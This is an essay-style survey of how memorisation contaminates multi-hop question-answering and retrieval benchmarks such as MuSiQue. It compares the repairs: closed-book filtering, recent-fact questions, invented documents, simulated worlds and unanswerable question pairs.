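Filtering out questions that a model can answer from memory changes the mix of questions as well as their number. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and a model answers 80% of the first group and 10% of the second from memory. After the filter, 82% of the remaining questions are about obscure subjects. These subjects are often harder to search for too, so the filtered benchmark may rank retrieval systems by how well they handle rare names.

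Wrong reference answers also become more common. A model that knows the true answer to a mislabelled question will fail to match the reference, so the question survives. If a share *e* of the reference answers are wrong and the model answers a share *c* of the correctly labelled questions from memory, the share of wrong references after filtering is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)).

A better filter model leaves a larger share of errors among the remaining questions. If 5% of the questions are wrong at the start, that share rises to 9% when *c* is 0.46, about GLM-5.1's level on MuSiQue, and to 34% when *c* is 0.9.

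*Demystifying Deep Search* adds two checks to guard against this. The model that failed a question without evidence must give the reference answer when it has the whole chain of evidence, and must fail again when any one piece is missing. A question with a wrong reference answer will usually fail the first check. But the checks also discard questions whose evidence is hard to read, and they guarantee that the model used for filtering will do well with the gold documents.

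Filtering keeps the closed-book scores of the filter models low. In RECON, at most one of the three models answered any remaining question correctly during filtering, so their average on those questions could not have exceeded one third. Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book floor of 5.7%. Measuring how much memory helps on a filtered benchmark requires a model that was not used to filter it.

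### Questions about recent facts

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. Its program starts with Wikidata, where many facts have start and end dates. It groups facts that share a subject and relation, such as the teams Lionel Messi has played for, and sorts them by date. Messi's time at Paris Saint-Germain ended on June 30, 2023, and he joined Inter Miami on July 15, so Inter Miami is a new answer for a model with an earlier cutoff. The program also checks that the new team differs from the old one, which excludes cases where a player left a team and came back.

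Next, the program searches the revision history of Messi's Wikipedia article for a version dated after the start date. It keeps that version if the summary names both Messi and Inter Miami. A template turns the fact into a question about which team Messi plays for. To make a multi-hop question, the program adds another fact about the new answer. Inter Miami's head coach was Gerardo Martino, so the question becomes who the head coach of Messi's team is. The model receives both articles. Human checkers judged about 97% of a sample of answers correct.

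Only the first link in the chain has to be new. The program compares Messi's old and new teams, but the published procedure does not compare the old and new final answers. If a player moves between two clubs in the same country, a model that knows only the old club can still name the right country. A model that has never seen news of Messi's transfer might also guess Martino, who had coached him at Barcelona and for Argentina.

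*LIVESEARCHBENCH* also uses Wikidata but compares two snapshots of the whole database, from May and August 2025, and keeps facts that are new or different in the second. After removing ambiguous names and unhelpful relations, a program writes questions at three levels. The easiest questions ask for a single fact. Those at the next level add conditions until only one entity fits, such as a footballer who has played for three named clubs. The hardest make one condition vaguer, replacing "Al Nassr" with "a Saudi Arabian club", and add another hop. The program queries the database to confirm that each question has exactly one answer, and repeats this check after putting the question into words.

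This method's weakness is that a fact newly added to Wikidata can be old. If an editor adds a nineteenth-century painter's birthplace in June 2025, it may have been in models' training data for years. AntiLeakBench largely avoids this problem by using start dates.

The developers built a second batch the same way from changes in late 2021, which the models had probably seen in training. The retrieval scores below are for standard RAG with up to three passages.

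| EM (%) | 2021 facts, no documents | 2021 facts, retrieval | 2025 facts, no documents | 2025 facts, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7 | 36.3 | 2.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 40.3 | 6.1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9 | 52.8 | 7.0 | 26.6 |

Models are less able to answer the 2025 questions from memory. The developers also write that retrieval has "a substantially larger advantage" on these questions, but only the relative gain is larger. Retrieval multiplied the 14B model's score by 3.8 on the 2025 facts and by 2.5 on the 2021 facts, but it added 20 points in 2025 and 32 in 2021. The smaller Qwen models show the same pattern, and Llama gained about 10 points on each batch.

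New questions can therefore leave less room to compare retrieval systems because, although models know fewer of the answers, the evidence is harder to find. The larger models scored lower on single-fact questions about 2025 than on questions with several conditions (18.8% against 21.0%, averaged over all methods). The developers suggest that single-fact questions often concern rare or new entities that search indexes barely cover, while extra conditions give the search more information to use.

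In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built questions from recent preprints in artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics. Their program extracts a graph of facts from the papers, picks a path through it, and has a language model write a question from the path and its supporting text. Their results contradict their assumption that the answers are newer than the models' training data and therefore cannot come from memory alone.

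| DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy (%) | AI | Governance | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 37.8 | 43.6 | 39.9 |
| Standard RAG | 43.7 | 41.8 | 48.6 |
| Best system | 75.7 | 69.2 | 75.9 |

On the governance questions, standard RAG did slightly worse than no documents at all.

Much of the closed-book success comes from counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if a method or condition were different. Qwen2.5-72B answered 83% to 92% of these without documents when it reasoned step by step, probably because a cautious general answer is often acceptable. Without the counterfactual questions, its closed-book score on governance falls from 39% to 27%.

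That is still a high score for questions that were supposed to be unanswerable. The model also answered between 18% and 26% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Wu and colleagues object to other benchmarks built from newly published material because a new paper repeats much that was already known, so a question based on it may not be about anything new. A question is only as new as the fact it asks about, and that fact can be known before the paper is published, the database is edited or even the event takes place. For example, Messi announced his move in June 2023, several weeks before it took effect.

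### When the facts stop being new

Lin and colleagues also show how the protection ends. They asked three Qwen models, without giving them any documents, questions about films and sports from CRAG, a dataset from March 2024.

| Accuracy without documents (%) | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | June 2023 | October 2023 | Mid-2024 |
| Films, all questions | 24.4 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
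| Films, fast-changing facts | 5.4 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Sports, all questions | 16.2 | 23.8 | 32.7 |
| Sports, fast-changing facts | 3.8 | 11.6 | 27.4 |

Accuracy on fast-changing sports facts rose sevenfold between models with cutoffs about a year apart. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as the other two models, so size cannot explain the rise. Better reasoning may explain some of it, but accuracy rose much more steeply on fast-changing facts than on all questions, which points to newer knowledge.

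The 2025 questions in LiveSearchBench will also lose diagnostic value. Their facts date from August 2025 at the latest, so any model with training data from 2026 may know them. The 14B model's closed-book score is three times as high on the 2021 batch as on the 2025 batch, which gives a rough idea of what to expect, though the developers caution that the two batches may also differ in difficulty.

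The reference answer can expire as well. When Lin and colleagues asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two*, which was correct at the time. Once he releases another film, a model that names it will be marked wrong. The undated Messi question has the same problem, which testers can avoid by stating a date in the question.

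A model's memory can also mislead it when facts have changed. Wu and colleagues found that most models scored lower on facts from after their cutoffs, even with the right document in the prompt, and concluded that memory had inflated the earlier scores. But in their multiple-choice test, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5% while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, slightly more than the drop in correct ones. A test built from changed facts therefore measures how well a model reads a document that contradicts its memory, which is harder than reading about something unfamiliar.

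Replacing expired questions is cheap if a program writes them. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,838 questions from 2,000 recent Wikipedia articles in 16 hours for about $18, or one cent per question. Human checkers accepted 94.5% of a sample of 200. Some questions use phrases such as "9 months ago", counted from September 29, 2025, so they become inaccurate unless the tester supplies that date.

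If every new model needs a new batch of questions, testers cannot tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the questions. They can still compare models on the same batch, provided that all the models' training data predate the facts being tested.

### Invented documents

A model can learn an invented fact only from the benchmark's own material. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had a data company produce 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, describing people, places and events that do not exist. Workers in India wrote the documents and five questions for each, earning 620 rupees per document, or about 11 million rupees in total. Their pay works out to roughly $1.50 per question at 2024 exchange rates, 150 times the cost of IRB's automatically generated questions.

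Monteiro and colleagues released the dataset in five parts to delay contamination, scheduling the first for June 2024 and the last for June 2025. They considered the first part possibly leaked before its release because they had sent it to outside companies' models during testing. On this schedule, the last part had been public for almost 18 months by December 2026, so a current model could have trained on all five. Staging the release gave testers about a year of fresh material, and continuing would mean paying for more documents.

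Without documents, the models did poorly on RepLiQA but almost as well as usual on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions have real answers. With documents, all 18 models did better on TriviaQA than on RepLiQA, and Command R+'s recall was twice as high. The two datasets have different questions and documents, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Larger models were not reliably better on RepLiQA's invented material. For instance, Claude 3 Haiku outscored the larger Claude 3 Sonnet.

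Invented answers can still be guessable. One RepLiQA question asks what incident on a certain date drew attention to insiders' role in cybersecurity breaches at educational institutions. The answer is the ransomware attack on Greenfield University. A model that guesses "a ransomware attack" matches two of the five words in the reference answer after normalisation. RepLiQA also takes each answer from a single document, so it cannot replace MuSiQue as a multi-hop test.

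Questions that span several documents are easier to write about a simulated world. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, fills a database with invented facts and then generates documents from it with templates. In a set of leases, the same landlords and tenants appear in many documents with consistent details. A question can then require the total monthly rent from all of one landlord's leases, and a database query supplies the answer. A different random seed produces new names, facts and documents, so contamination of one set does not affect the next.

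But the templates remain the same, so a developer who trains a model on many generated sets can teach it where a lease states the rent, just as a model trained on MuSiQue's training questions learns what the dataset's questions look like. Roig also argues that a system that fails on the generated documents will fail on real ones, but that success on them does not guarantee it will work on real ones.

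RECON combines a simulated world with less uniform text. A program creates the events and the links between them, and a language model then writes each entry in the case file as prose. Its multi-hop questions require 3 to 10 steps. The RAG systems answered 20.6% of questions correctly when they retrieved all the evidence, but only 1.3% when they missed any of it, so answering from memory rarely masks a retrieval failure in RECON.

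RECON separates the RAG systems less well than this suggests. The four RAG versions, which ranged from a simple search to a combination of search methods, scored between 10.5% and 14.5%. The models that read the retrieved text failed about four in five questions even with complete evidence, so retrieving more evidence adds few correct answers. Part of the difficulty comes from the prose. When Moharir and colleagues gave models only the relevant evidence, accuracy was 20.5 points lower with the written entries than with the same facts as structured data.

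Invented material most directly tests how a system will handle documents that no model has seen, such as a company's internal records. It is a less direct test of performance on Wikipedia, where names have many variants, articles overlap and the reader model's background knowledge helps. When comparing retrievers, preventing answers from memory justifies using artificial text only if the reader model can answer most questions once it has the evidence.

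### Changing the task

Another approach keeps real facts but leaves hints out of the questions. *Demystifying Deep Search* uses questions that do not state the steps or include details that would identify the answer. For example, its question about Kane Cornes's father does not mention that the father is a former footballer who presents a radio show and is at least 20 years older than his wife.

To make this a multi-hop search, the developers remove the direct link between the two men's Wikipedia pages and find the shortest route through other links. Here, the route runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole and her husband, Graham Cornes. The search environment hides each name until the agent has opened the previous page on the route, so the agent cannot find Graham Cornes through an unrelated article.

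Hiding names in the corpus does not change what a model remembers. Removing the steps from the question makes it easier to answer from memory, because the model needs only one fact, the name of Kane's father. If it knows any given fact with probability 0.5, it can answer the short question half the time but can follow the three-step version only one time in eight. The benchmark's protection against answers from memory therefore comes from its closed-book filter, which used one model, Qwen3-235B. The scoring also deliberately credits agents that combine searching with remembered facts.

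The benchmark is better understood as a test of whether an agent can plan a search. o3-Pro, the best of 25 models from 2025, answered 56.0% of the 200 questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 50.5%. GPT-5 had enough information, from its search or its training, to answer 79% of them, which means many of its failures came after the search.

MuSiQue-Full pairs each question with an unanswerable version that lacks the evidence for one hop. A model that answers both gets no credit, which penalizes answering from memory. The data have been available since 2021, so this control needs no new questions.

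However, a model can score low on the MuSiQue-Full pairs without having memorized any answers, because many models are poor at declining to answer. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, GPT-5 had an F1 of 8.9 for refusing when, and only when, it lacked sufficient evidence, and the best model scored 54.0.

The wrong answers can help separate the two causes. When evidence for the last hop is missing, the paragraphs do not contain the final answer. A model that gives the reference answer must have remembered or guessed it, while one that gives some other name has only failed to decline. When evidence for an earlier hop is missing, the final answer may still be in the text, and a model could find it through disconnected reasoning.

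A model could also pass by using surface differences between the two sets of passages instead of reasoning. *ChainCheck* reports that, on its own altered versions of MuSiQue questions, a simple classifier using only features such as word overlap and length picked out the complete set of passages in 92% of pairs when the other set lacked one hop. The classifier was right in only 57% of pairs when the other set had a changed bridge entity instead. MuSiQue-Full rebuilds the whole set of paragraphs for the second copy, which may leave weaker surface cues, but a tester should run the same kind of classifier on it before treating a high score as evidence of reasoning.

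### The repairs compared

| Repair | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book filter | Questions the filter models know or can guess | Knowledge held by other models; a larger share of obscure and mislabelled questions | One short prompt per question and model | Until a reader knows more than the filter models |
| Recent facts | Memory of the answer, if the fact is truly new | Guesses, old facts in new sources, outdated memories | About one cent per question if automatic | Until a reader's training data include the facts |
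| Commissioned documents | Absorbed knowledge | Guesses; contamination after release | About $1.50 per question in workers' pay | Until a model trains on the documents |
| Simulated world | Absorbed knowledge and memorized items | Familiarity with the templates; artificial text | Mostly the initial programming | As long as testers generate new sets |
| Hidden links and no hints | Shortcuts in the question and corpus | Memory of the answer | A controlled search environment and human checks | Until a reader remembers the answers |
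| Unanswerable twins | Credit for answering regardless of the text | Surface clues; poor refusal that looks like memory | Twice as many prompts | Until a model memorizes which copies are answerable |

Questions about a simulated world stay useful longest, because testers can generate a new set whenever they need one. Filtering questions and using recent facts take little effort, but testers have to recheck both methods with every new model.

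### Controls for studies that still use MuSiQue

A study can also keep MuSiQue and measure the effect of memory. It should report each reader's closed-book and gold-document scores on the same questions as the main test, with the same scoring rule and freedom to reason in writing. The closed-book prompt should ask for a best guess. The study should also report each reader's exact model version and training cutoff, since the scores apply only to that model.

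Studies that compare retrieval systems with a shared reader should report two scores, one for all questions and one for those the reader cannot answer from memory. This filter stays current because each study repeats it with its own reader. Giving the reader several closed-book attempts at each question would make the split depend less on luck. The score for all questions still matters because the filtered set will contain a higher proportion of obscure subjects and wrong reference answers.

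MuSiQue labels its gold paragraphs, so a study can also report accuracy separately for questions where the retriever found all, some or none of them. High accuracy on questions where it found none suggests that the reader model is answering from memory or guessing. Where it found only some, high accuracy suggests that the model is filling in the missing information, which the closed-book score alone does not measure.

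When the reader model is given a fixed set of paragraphs, the study should include the unanswerable version of each question. It should report the paired score and how often the model gives the original answer when the evidence for the last hop is missing.

The study should disclose whether the retriever, the query writer or the reader was trained on MuSiQue or on the single-hop datasets behind it. This may be impossible to establish for closed models, which makes it more important to also run the same systems on a newly generated multi-hop set and check whether their ranking depends on MuSiQue. If a system leads only on MuSiQue, the cause could be memorization, training on similar questions or a method that suits Wikipedia text, so the study should not attribute the lead to better retrieval in general.
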